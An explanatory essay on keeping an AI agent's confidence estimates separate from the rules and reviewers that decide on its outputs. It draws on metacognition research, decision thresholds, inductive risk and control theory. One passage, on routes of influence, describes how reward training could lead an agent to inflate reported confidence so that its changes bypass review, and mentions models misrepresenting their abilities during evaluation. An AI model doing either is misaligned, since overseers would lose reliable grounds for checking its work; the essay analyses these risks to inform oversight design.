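# Separating an AI's reasoning from its governance, and what self-assessed uncertainty adds to oversight

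## What separating reasoning from governance would mean

Self-assessment, in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, is the system's own estimate of how likely its answer or action is to be right. Governance is the set of rules, programs and people that determine what the system may do and what happens to its outputs. In a simple arrangement, the system supplies the estimate, and someone else, or a program that someone else wrote, uses it to decide. The appeal is that reasoning and governance stay separate, with neither interfering with the other. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on what counts as interference.

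Suppose a coding agent is working on a company's billing software. Invoices dated 29 February fail, and a developer asks the agent to fix them. The agent reads the code, writes an eleven-line change and reports 0.7 confidence that the change is correct. If the agent is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the changes it reports at 0.7 are correct. The company's release system merges any change with a reported confidence of 0.9 or more into the live code and sends the rest to a human reviewer, so this one goes to the reviewer, who can accept it, return it with a comment or reject it. This invented example has the three parts needed to discuss the question: the agent's change, its reported confidence in that change, and a decision about merging that the agent does not make.

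### How the agent produces a change and a number

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes an agent of this kind as a large language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps the agent running in a loop. In the billing case, the harness runs the tests, sends the eleven lines to the release system and pauses the agent until a verdict comes back. Some governance can therefore sit in software beside the model, so the line between reasoning and governance need not be the line between machine and human.

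The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One pass through the network turns the text so far into a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so writing eleven lines of code takes many passes. Everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes afterwards, so once the number "0.7" is in the agent's text, any later token may depend on it.

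Within a single pass, the network represents the text as long lists of numbers and sends them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. If h(n) is the list after layer n and F(n) is that layer's computation, then h(n) = h(n−1) + F(n)(h(n−1)). These intermediate lists are the internal activations, and the network computes the token probabilities from the last one.

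An agent's confidence can be measured in several ways. The harness can ask the agent to state a number, or ask "Is this change correct?" and look up the probability of the token "yes". Researchers can also measure confidence directly from the activations. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing, so a description of "the model's confidence" is incomplete without the source of the number.

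Researchers read activations with a probe, which is a small classifier. They run the model on many past changes already known to be correct or faulty, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two apart from those records alone. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent would write the same eleven lines with or without a probe attached.

With steering, by contrast, researchers add a vector to the activations in the middle of a pass and observe how the output changes. Suppose they find a direction in which the activations for correct and faulty changes differ. If they push the activations towards "faulty" and the agent starts to rerun its tests, that would be evidence that what the direction represents affects the agent's behaviour. A probe cannot supply such evidence, because information may be present in a layer without contributing to the result. Van Duijn and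 colleagues call this limitation the causal gap. A sufficiently powerful probe may even learn to classify the code as correct or faulty on its own, instead of decoding a judgement that the network has made. An overseer could therefore get a useful number from a probe without knowing whether the agent acts on the same information.

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable weights in its layers. In pretraining, developers adjust these parameters so that the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. Later they train the model with rewards. In one common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and the language model's parameters are adjusted to favour answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and code, a checking program can do the scoring instead, giving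 +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. Both methods reinforce whatever raised the reward, so if the reward depends on the confidence that the agent reports, training will shape the report as well as the code.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists needed to distinguish an estimate from its use well before language models existed, to study how students judge and manage their own memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides the processes involved into an object-level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, it flows the other way and modifies the object-level by starting, continuing or ending an action. The paper compares monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The relation is asymmetric because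 the object-level has no model of the meta-level.

A student learning vocabulary uses both monitoring and control. She monitors her learning when she judges how well she has mastered a word. She controls it when she compares that judgement with the mastery she wants for the exam and stops studying the word once the judgement is high enough. Her judgement determines when she stops even if it is wrong. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring themselves. They compare introspection to a telescope that a student of optics examines for distortions, whereas an early astronomer would have trusted the view. The coding agent's 0.7 should likewise be treated as data about the agent, and its reliability has to be tested.

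Nelson and Narens argue that control by itself yields no information about the object-level, so a system also needs a monitoring component that is "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of control. Separation is at least a coherent idea, because one can define an estimate without saying what it is for. Whether a given brain or network keeps monitoring and control separate is an empirical question. Nelson and Narens also describe the extreme case, a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but no control over it. A probe whose readings nobody acts on would be such a mechanism.

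The word "control" is ambiguous when people outside the system also control it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large language models, uses clearer terms, calling metacognitive monitoring "self-assessment" and metacognitive control "self-regulation". The agent is self-regulating when it reruns its tests because its own estimate is low. The reviewer is exercising oversight when they send the change back. Oversight is the part of governance that watches a running system and can correct it, stop it or escalate the case. It is important to distinguish self-regulation from oversight because the same low estimate can trigger both.

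Liu and colleagues also separate two qualities of a self-assessment. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is how closely it matches the actual chance of being right. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Some researchers mean an ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations. Others mean a combination of reflection, assessment and control, and many apply the word to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. A report that a model "has metacognition" may therefore mean that it assesses itself, regulates itself or only revises its output.

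*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) argues against separating the uncertainty estimate from the decisions it informs. It distinguishes self-monitoring, self-evaluation, self-control and self-adaptation, and counts monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. An estimate that is only reported is therefore an isolated diagnostic. In the paper's notation, monitoring and evaluation turn intermediate material, such as a draft or a set of samples, into a signal z. A policy π maps z to an action a, such as revising, abstaining or calling a tool, and adaptation carries the consequences into the system's next state. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi regard capability and governance as mutually enabling, and would rather build π into the system than add it afterwards.

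This is a serious objection to treating self-assessment as a finished product, but a weaker objection to separating reasoning from governance than it seems. "Available for control" is a weaker condition than "used by the system for control", and it doesn't specify who holds π, which in the billing case is the company. Ji and colleagues allow regulation to be spread across models, tools, users and organizations, so on their account the release rule and the reviewer could belong to the same self-governing arrangement as the agent. Their criterion excludes only an estimate that has no use, but putting an estimate to use is the real difficulty.

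### Why a useful estimate cannot be without effect

The difficulty takes the form of a short argument.

A signal informs oversight only if some value of it would change what the overseer does. A Stanford tutorial, *Value-of-Information*, includes this premise from decision theory: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." Suppose merging a correct change is worth 10 to a company, merging a faulty one costs it 40, and a review costs 4 and catches every fault. Half of the agent's changes arrive with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.7, and both numbers are accurate. If the overseer never sees them, the best policy is to review everything, which brings in an average of 4.25 per change, compared with 1.25 for merging everything. An overseer who sees them can merge the 0.95 changes, which average 7.5, and review the others, which average 3. The overall average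 rises to 5.25, so the confidence numbers are worth 1 per change. If the company's insurer then requires a review of every change, the average falls back to 4.25 whatever the agent reports, and the numbers are worth nothing even though they are as accurate as before.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the general test for whether an observation is material to a decision. It draws the decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and from observations to the decisions that can use them. An observation is material if deleting its arrow to the decision lowers the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. (The paper credits the underlying notion, value of information, to Howard in 1966.) In the example, the highest expected utility is 5.25 with the arrow and 4.25 without it. With the insurer's demand in force, the two figures are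 equal, so the observation is not material.

The premise requires only that "some value" make a difference. The 0.7 on the leap-year fix made none, because the fix would have gone to the reviewer even without a number, but a report of 0.95 would have changed the outcome. Usefulness is a property of the whole arrangement, and a useful signal can leave most individual decisions unchanged.

The argument also requires that what the overseer does changes what the system ends up doing. If the overseer's verdict changed nothing, the overseer would have no use for the 0.7 or any other number. For oversight, this premise is close to true by definition, since correcting, stopping and escalating are all ways of changing what happens next. If the reviewer returns the eleven lines with a comment, the comment enters the agent's text and the next draft will probably differ. If the release rule merges them,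 the agent's next task starts from different code. Everitt and colleagues include a related condition in their graphical test for whether an observation can be worth having. The test counts only the utilities downstream of the decision.

Together, the premises imply that a self-assessment cannot inform oversight without having some effect. Similarly, the time traveller can gather as much information as she likes, but history changes as soon as somebody uses it.

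Keeping the estimates only as a record would delay their effect rather than remove it. The company could log every number, let none of them influence a release, and study the log at the end of the year. But the study is worth doing only if it might lead to something, such as wider or narrower permissions for the agent.

A better reply is that "behaviour" can mean either an outcome or a disposition, which is how the agent responds to a given input. Suppose the reviewer throws the eleven lines away and restarts the agent on the same request with the same text. The outcome changes, but the disposition does not, because the network is unchanged and each possible draft is as probable as it was before. The argument shows that a useful estimate must affect outcomes, but not that it must affect dispositions or the content of the work it is about. Whether it affects those depends on how the estimate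 is passed on.

### Four routes of influence

The shortest route is inside the agent, which may use its own assessment to change its answer. This self-regulation can be visible or hidden. In the visible form, the agent writes "0.7", the number becomes part of its input, and it then writes a more cautious version of the change. Engineers can block this by waiting until the work is finished, asking for the number in a copy of the conversation, and discarding the copy. The hidden form is harder to block. Later layers of the network may pick up information that earlier layers have added about the quality of the draft, within a single pass and before anyone has asked for a number. A probe does not create this influence and cannot remove it.

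Training opens another route when the reward depends on the assessment or on something that follows from it. The developers might score the agent on how well its reported confidence matches the test results. They might also reward it whenever the company merges a change, perhaps without thinking about confidence at all. The danger in the second scheme is what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can influence its utility through a particular variable. Their example is a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect users' opinions, and the designers do not want the system to gain clicks by making opinions more extreme. To isolate the unwanted path, one holds the post fixed and asks how many clicks it would get from a user whose opinions a different post had shaped.

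Suppose the billing agent's eleven lines stay the same, but its reported confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.95, and this change acts only through the release rule. The company now merges the fix without review, and the reward goes up although the code is no better. Training on that reward would push reported confidence upwards. Liu and colleagues mention the related risk that a model with good access to its own states could use that access to misrepresent its abilities during an evaluation.

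Influence can also pass through shared parameters, even when the agent never consults its confidence estimate and is not rewarded for any consequence of it. The agent uses largely the same weights to estimate its confidence and to write code, so training it to report confidence more accurately may also change its code on tasks where nobody asks for an estimate. A separate probe avoids this problem because developers can train its small set of parameters while the network stays frozen.

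Finally, the estimate can affect outcomes through the overseer's reaction. The company wants this effect, and by the argument above, the estimate is useless without it. But the estimate may also influence the overseer in ways the company didn't intend. A reviewer who sees 0.95 may read the code less carefully than one who sees no number. Ji and colleagues point to research in which confidence cues either helped people rely on a system to the right degree or led them to rely on it too much, depending on how the cues were presented and used.

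Separation can hold on one of these routes and fail on another. If the company takes the agent's confidence from a probe on a frozen network, shows it only to the reviewer, and keeps every verdict out of later training, it closes the routes through reward and shared parameters and deliberately leaves the route through the overseer open. It remains unknown whether the agent uses the same internal information to regulate itself. If the agent instead writes the number into its own text and later training rewards merged changes, all four routes are open. The reviewer may see the same confidence score of 0.7 in both cases.

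## When estimating and deciding can be done separately

The company in the billing example merges any change that its coding agent reports with at least 0.9 confidence. It could have picked 0.6 or 0.99. The right threshold depends on how much the company gains from a correct change and loses from a faulty one. The agent can estimate how likely its code is to work without knowing either amount.

### The threshold

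Let p be the probability that an action is right. Suppose that a right action is worth G, that a wrong one costs L, and that deferring to a person or another system is worth 0. The expected value of acting is then pG − (1 − p)L. This is at least 0 when

p ≥ L / (G + L),

so the best rule is to act at or above that threshold and defer below it.

If G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.9. Acting on an estimate of 0.7 would yield 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average, so it is better to defer. If L falls to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and acting on the same estimate yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Both thresholds could apply to the leap-year fix at the same time if one team wants it for live invoices and another for a test copy of the billing system. The two teams can share the agent's estimate and still decide differently, because their values determine the threshold.

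The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Deferring is seldom worth exactly 0, but the formula still works if G and L measure the difference from deferring. With the earlier figures of 10 for a correct merge, 40 lost on a faulty one and 4 for a review, skipping the review saves 4 if the change is correct, so G = 4, and loses 40 − 4 if it is faulty, so L = 36. The threshold is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9, which is the company's release rule. If reviewers became busier and the figure for a review rose from 4 to 6, the threshold would fall to 0.85, even if the agent stayed the same.

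Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow with a 1970 proof that a rule of this kind is optimal. Researchers who test language models express this rule using different scoring scales. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give 1 point for a right answer and subtract λ for a wrong one, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering earns p − τ on average and the threshold is τ. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests of language models state the threshold in the prompt. Their penalties of 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9 are the two cases worked above.

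None of this makes p accurate. If the changes the agent reports at 0.9 are correct only eight times in ten, then with G = 1 and L = 9 the company loses an average of 1 on each one it merges, even though it applies the rule correctly. The person who sets the threshold therefore has to know how often changes reported at a given p are actually correct.

The agent's confidence estimate must also stay the same when the stakes change. If the agent reported 0.6 instead of 0.7 because it was told that errors carried a high penalty, the company would count the penalty twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested several commercial and open models by stating penalties from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt, which correspond to thresholds from about 0.09 to 0.99. The models' reported confidence hardly changed, so in this respect the estimates were suitable for separate use.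 The models' decisions hardly changed either, and they kept answering almost every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer was far larger than the reward for a right one.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own choices about whether to answer and applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to their reported confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models they list at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten scores still stayed below 0, the score of a model that never answers. The separate rule corrected the decisions but not the confidence estimates they relied on, and the answers that passed the threshold were, on the whole, still right less often than it required.

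Moon found a similar limit in small open models. Raising an outside threshold never makes a model answer more questions. The models' own decisions did not guarantee this. But the guarantee does not cover the quality of the answers. When Moon adjusted the confidence scores using one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another, an outside threshold of 0.75 did worse than an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain".

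A model may also have its own threshold. Kumaran and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), estimate it as the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first success in training a single model to follow thresholds set by users. The arithmetic is the same wherever the threshold sits, and it does not determine who should choose G and L.

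### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether anyone can keep values out of an estimate. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists cannot do their work without value judgments. Others had pointed out that scientists use values to choose their problems, and that they are human beings with preferences. Rudner found those arguments weak, because an opponent can reply that such values lie outside the scientific method. His own argument is about the method:

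- Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
- No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgments as scientists. Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that may be defective. We should want far more confidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. In the notation above, L is much larger for the drug, so the threshold is higher. Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

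Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists' job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Other people can then act on those probabilities. Jeffrey compares a batch of polio vaccine with a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if sample tests gave each batch the same probability of being good, it could be rational to use the bearings and throw away the vaccine.

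Rudner could agree with that much. Jeffrey adds that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. A physician may want it for children and a veterinarian for pet monkeys. Suppose the probability that the vaccine is safe is 0.99, the veterinarian's threshold is 0.95 and the physician's is 0.9999. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis for everyone misleads the physician, and one who rejects it misleads the veterinarian. Adopting the strictest threshold would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each apply their own threshold.

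This is also the best reason for a coding agent to report 0.7 instead of "ready to merge". A verdict has somebody's G and L built into it, and a team with different ones cannot remove them. Jeffrey allows that the scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use. An agent could do that too if it knew every use in advance, but a scientific law or shared code may have uses that nobody has thought of yet.

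Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that determining that a probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He still considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability and the fact that physics books print Maxwell's equations without giving their degree of confirmation. He wrote that such difficulties might defeat the probabilistic view of science but could not save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

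Each seems to be right about a different act. A thermometer can show 19 degrees without anybody weighing the consequences of a wrong reading at that moment, and a network can compute 0.7 in the same way. But somebody had to decide that the thermometer was accurate enough to sell. The engineers who checked the agent's confidence against, say, 500 past changes also had to decide that 500 was enough, and they would have wanted more for software that runs a pacemaker.

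Uncertainty about the probability itself matters less than Rudner's reply suggests, at least for a single decision between acting and deferring, because the expected value of acting is linear in p. If the engineers think the true rate for changes like the leap-year fix is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, acting has the same expected value as if they knew the rate was 0.7. They need to get the average right, but the spread around it makes no difference until someone has the chance to reduce it.

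### Values that enter before the estimate

Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report only probabilities assumes that they can reach a probability without having already chosen which errors to risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, rejects this assumption, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals.

Before the experiment, the researchers must choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals they will treat as an effect. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which hurts industry, and missed effects lead to weak regulation, which hurts public health. A larger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but at the time a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

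Someone then has to classify the data. Regulators came to rely on a 1978 study of liver tumours in female rats given dioxin, by Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different counts each time. In 1990 seven of them settled the disputed slides by majority vote. How dangerous dioxin looks depends on whether pathologists call the borderline growths harmless or malignant. Hiding the dose would normally prevent them from foreseeing the effect of that choice, but it could not here, because the slides from the two higher doses, where most of the borderline cases were, also showed signs of poisoning that pathologists recognise.

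Finally, the researchers must choose a model to interpret the results. One model assumes there is a dose below which dioxin has no effect, and another assumes the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. With 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1% rise in cancer at the lowest dose, so the data were compatible with both models.

Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which a wish counts as a reason for a conclusion, from an indirect role, in which the consequences of error help determine how much evidence to demand. She defends only the indirect role within scientific reasoning. But by the time a probability reaches a public official, the scientists may have taken several risks of error that the official never hears about and so cannot weigh.

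Anyone who measures a language model's confidence has a similar problem, because they must first decide which of its past answers were correct. Moon used a language model as the main grader and a string-matching program as a check. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the model agreed with the labels blind raters had settled on in 97.1% of cases, and the program agreed in 83.8%. Two of the study's seven hypothesis tests came out differently when the program was used as the grader instead.

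The billing company would face the same choice. A change might pass every test but make the code harder to maintain. If the people who label past changes count such changes as faulty, a well-calibrated agent will report lower estimates from then on. The team that runs the live system may want that, while the team with the test copy may not care about maintenance. The two teams could then no longer share one estimate, because they would be asking about different events.

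Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), accepts that these choices arise if scientists must answer yes or no, or give a single figure. But he denies that every report, however carefully hedged, must involve a substantial risk of error. In a later book, Douglas had argued that even a statement of uncertainty might be wrong, and that treating this second uncertainty as unimportant is "always a moral judgment". Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. They can give a range, repeat the analysis with other models and significance levels, or state only what the evidence has not ruled out.

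Betz's example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest state, the processes behind a variable are poorly understood, and authors should report just that. In higher states, they may give the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, a range or a likelihood. They may give a full probability distribution only in the highest state. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz therefore does not require a probability in every case.

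Ranges often suffice for the threshold rule. If the agent reports that its fix has a chance of between 0.6 and 0.8 of being correct, a team with a threshold of 0.9 defers and a team with a threshold of 0.5 acts. But a team with G = 1 and L = 3 has a threshold of 0.75, which lies inside the range, so the formula no longer determines whether it should act. The team must choose how to treat a range that falls on both sides of its threshold, and a cautious team will choose differently from a bold one. The agent could avoid ever being wrong by reporting "between 0 and 1", but that range would not help any team decide. Betz's method can keep values out of the report, but sometimes only by making the report too imprecise to base a decision on.

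Philosophers still disagree about whether estimating and deciding can be separated, though *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the ideal of value-free science appears to have lost support among them since 2000. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results. The form also matters for an AI system. If the interface allows only "high" or "low" confidence, whoever draws the line between them has already set a threshold for everyone who uses the ratings.

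In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject two claims they find in Douglas's argument: that science's own standards are too weak to determine how much evidence is enough, and that social values could legitimately do so instead. In their view, a significance level governs whether researchers accept a pattern in the data as real, and a theory needs much more support than that. They see the rest of the problem as the ordinary fallibility of science, which social values would not cure.

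Sterkenburg argues in *Values in Machine Learning* that building a learning algorithm in practice involves value judgments, though some arguments that such algorithms must be value-laden are too hasty. The billing case fits this view. The threshold can fully account for the harm of a bad merge, but it can't settle what counts as correct or how much checking the estimate needs. People other than the agent can make both choices and record them where the teams that use the estimate will see them.

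### The separation principle

Control engineers have a theorem about the same division of labour, called the separation principle. They often have to steer something, such as a ship, whose state they can measure only roughly. The principle gives conditions under which they can separately design the part that estimates the state and the part that acts on the estimate, without any loss of performance.

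Let x be the ship's distance to the right of its course. In each step the helmsman makes a correction u, and the current adds a random push w. A satellite receiver gives a reading y that contains a random error v. Writing x′ for the distance one step later,

x′ = x + u + w and y = x + v.

Let m be the current best estimate of x, with error e = x − m. The estimator knows what correction the helmsman made, so it adds u to its estimate and gets m + u. The new error is

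x′ − (m + u) = (x + u + w) − (m + u) = e + w.

The correction cancels out of the estimate's error. Suppose the ship is 4 metres off course and the estimate is 3. If the helmsman does nothing, the estimate stays at 3 and the ship is at 4 + w. If the helmsman steers 3 metres to the left, the estimate becomes 0 and the ship is at 1 + w. The error is 1 + w either way.

The next reading does not reintroduce u into the error. The estimator moves a fraction K of the way from its estimate to the new reading, which has a random error v′. The estimate's error becomes (1 − K)(e + w) − Kv′. The best K depends only on how noisy the current and the receiver are, so an engineer can design the whole estimator without knowing how anybody will steer.

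The helmsman's side is just as simple if the cost is quadratic. Suppose the aim is to keep the average of x′² + u² as low as possible, so that large deviations and large corrections are both expensive. If P is the variance of e and Q the variance of w, this average equals

(m + u)² + u² + P + Q.

The best correction is u = −m/2, whatever P and Q are. Uncertainty adds the same penalty to every option, so the helmsman should steer as if the estimate were true. Over many steps the fraction is no longer one half, but the same reasoning holds. Engineers call the estimator a Kalman filter and the controller a linear-quadratic regulator.

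The standard theorem has three conditions. The system must be linear, as x + u + w is, so that the correction moves the ship and the estimate by the same amount. The noise must be Gaussian, or bell-shaped, which makes this simple way of updating the estimate the best one, though some versions of the theorem drop this condition and use a more complicated estimator. The cost must also be quadratic. If there were rocks to the right of the course, the cost would not be quadratic, and the helmsman would need P as well as m, because he would keep further left the less certain the position was. The decision to merge is closer to the case with the rocks. A company that knew only the agent's best guess, that the fix is correct, would merge it, but the 0.7 gives it a reason to be careful.

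### When an action also teaches

The cancellation in the example also depends on steering having no effect on the receiver. Suppose the estimate has a variance of 1 before a reading and the receiver's noise also has a variance of 1. Combining the estimate and the reading optimally leaves a variance of (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Now suppose that slowing the ship steadies the antenna and cuts the noise variance to 0.25. The variance after the reading is then (1 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

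If the helmsman can later cancel whatever deviation the estimator finds, the remaining squared deviation averages 0.5 at full speed and 0.2 at the lower speed. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 0.3. But it does nothing to bring the ship back on course, so a helmsman who treated the estimate as exact would never slow down. The best action now depends on what the helmsman will learn from it, so the engineer can no longer design the estimator and the controller separately.

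Feldbaum named the theory of such problems "dual control" in 1960. A dual controller has to control the system using what it knows and also experiment to learn more, and these aims may conflict. For example, the driver of an unfamiliar car may brake hard on an empty road to find out how the brakes respond, although this is uncomfortable and slows the trip. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step, can in principle find the best balance. The calculation is often far too large to carry out, so engineers use approximations. In reinforcement learning, this conflict is called the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

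Separation can fail even when the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the loss quadratic. Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a two-step problem involving two controllers that cannot communicate. The first controller sees the starting state exactly and may shift it, but the shift adds to their shared loss. The second sees only a noisy reading of the result and may shift the state again without penalty. The square of the final state is then added to the loss.

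In one example, the starting state has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the reading noise has standard deviation 1, and the first shift carries a penalty of 0.04 times its square. If both controllers use linear rules, the lowest average total penalty is 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive state to +5 and every negative one to −5, the average penalty for these shifts is about 0.40. The second controller can almost always distinguish +5 from −5 through the noise and cancel the state, so the average total is also about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear pair.

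The first controller's shift changes the state and also signals it to the other controller, by putting it where that controller can recognise it. A single controller that remembered everything it had seen would not need this signal. Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but did not find it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis later proved that a version with discrete values is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in the class NP.

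These results apply to language models only by analogy. A model that writes code is not a linear system, its mistakes do not follow a bell curve, and a faulty invoice does not have a quadratic cost. The separation principle therefore does not guarantee that a company can design its agent's confidence estimates and its release rule separately, and Witsenhausen's counterexample does not prove that it can't. The engineering results are useful because they show that it matters whether the action changes the quality of the estimate and whether everyone who acts has the same information.

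We can work out the first condition from the threshold formula, without control theory. Let G = 1 and L = 4, so that the threshold is 0.8, and suppose the agent reports 0.7. In one case, every change of this type has a 0.7 chance of being correct, and further tests would reveal nothing more. In another, half of these changes are easy and have a 0.9 chance of being correct, half are hard and have a 0.5 chance, and a longer test run would show which kind this one is. If the company has to decide at once, it defers in both cases. But in the second case it could run the test first and merge the easy changes, which are worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 each. Half the changes are easy, so the test is worth up to 0.25 per change, while in the first case it is worth nothing. A report of 0.7 is enough to choose between merging and deferring, but choosing whether to test requires an estimate of what the test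 would reveal.

The second condition fails in the billing example. The agent has read the whole code base, while the reviewer sees only eleven lines and a number. Suppose the agent could also have written a twenty-line version that runs slightly slower but whose correctness is obvious at a glance. The short version is better code, but the company may be better off with the long one once the reviewer's time and mistakes are counted. Similarly, the two controllers were better off when the first used effort to move the state to where the second could read it.

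## How a model's uncertainty is estimated and graded

The threshold rule takes the probability p as given. A company that merges every change reported at 0.9 or above assumes that about nine in ten of those changes are correct, and that correct changes tend to get higher numbers than faulty ones. Either assumption can hold without the other, so evaluators need more than one measure.

### Calibration and discrimination

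Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from the actual rate of being right. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If bin b holds n(b) of the N answers,

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|.

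The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.6, you would win four of the six possible bets, tie one and lose one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Random confidences would score about 0.5.

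The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can change only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best (lowest) expected score, provided the report doesn't affect whether the answer is right. If a fix has a 0.7 probability of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.95 gives about 0.27.

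Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 answers right. The constant model always reports 0.8. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. The sorting model reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 separates its right answers from its wrong ones. But it is badly calibrated, since none of the answers it reports at 0.95 are right. Its ECE is 0.198 if each of its two scores has a separate bin, and 0.182 if both fall into one bin from 0.9 to 1. This dependence on the bins is a known weakness of ECE.

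The constant model has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The sorting model's is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.95², or about 0.18, which looks slightly worse. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into components. Accuracy alone contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. Miscalibration adds to the score, and separating right answers from wrong ones reduces it. Both amounts are 0 for the constant model. For the sorting model, miscalibration adds 0.18 and separation subtracts 0.16. Models with opposite faults can therefore have similar Brier scores.

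In the earlier example, the billing company gains 10 from a correct merge, loses 40 on a faulty one and pays 4 for each review. Under its 0.9 rule, it reviews all of the constant model's changes and earns an average of 4 per change. Under the same rule, it merges all of the sorting model's changes and averages 0. If the company checks past results and raises the threshold to 0.97, it merges only the sorting model's correct changes, reviews the rest and averages 7.2.

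An overseer with a record of past results therefore needs discrimination most. They can correct miscalibrated scores themselves, but they can't use the scores to find the faulty changes if the model gives every change 0.8. Calibration matters more to an overseer without that record, such as a company that has just connected an agent to an unfamiliar code base, because they have to take the scores at face value.

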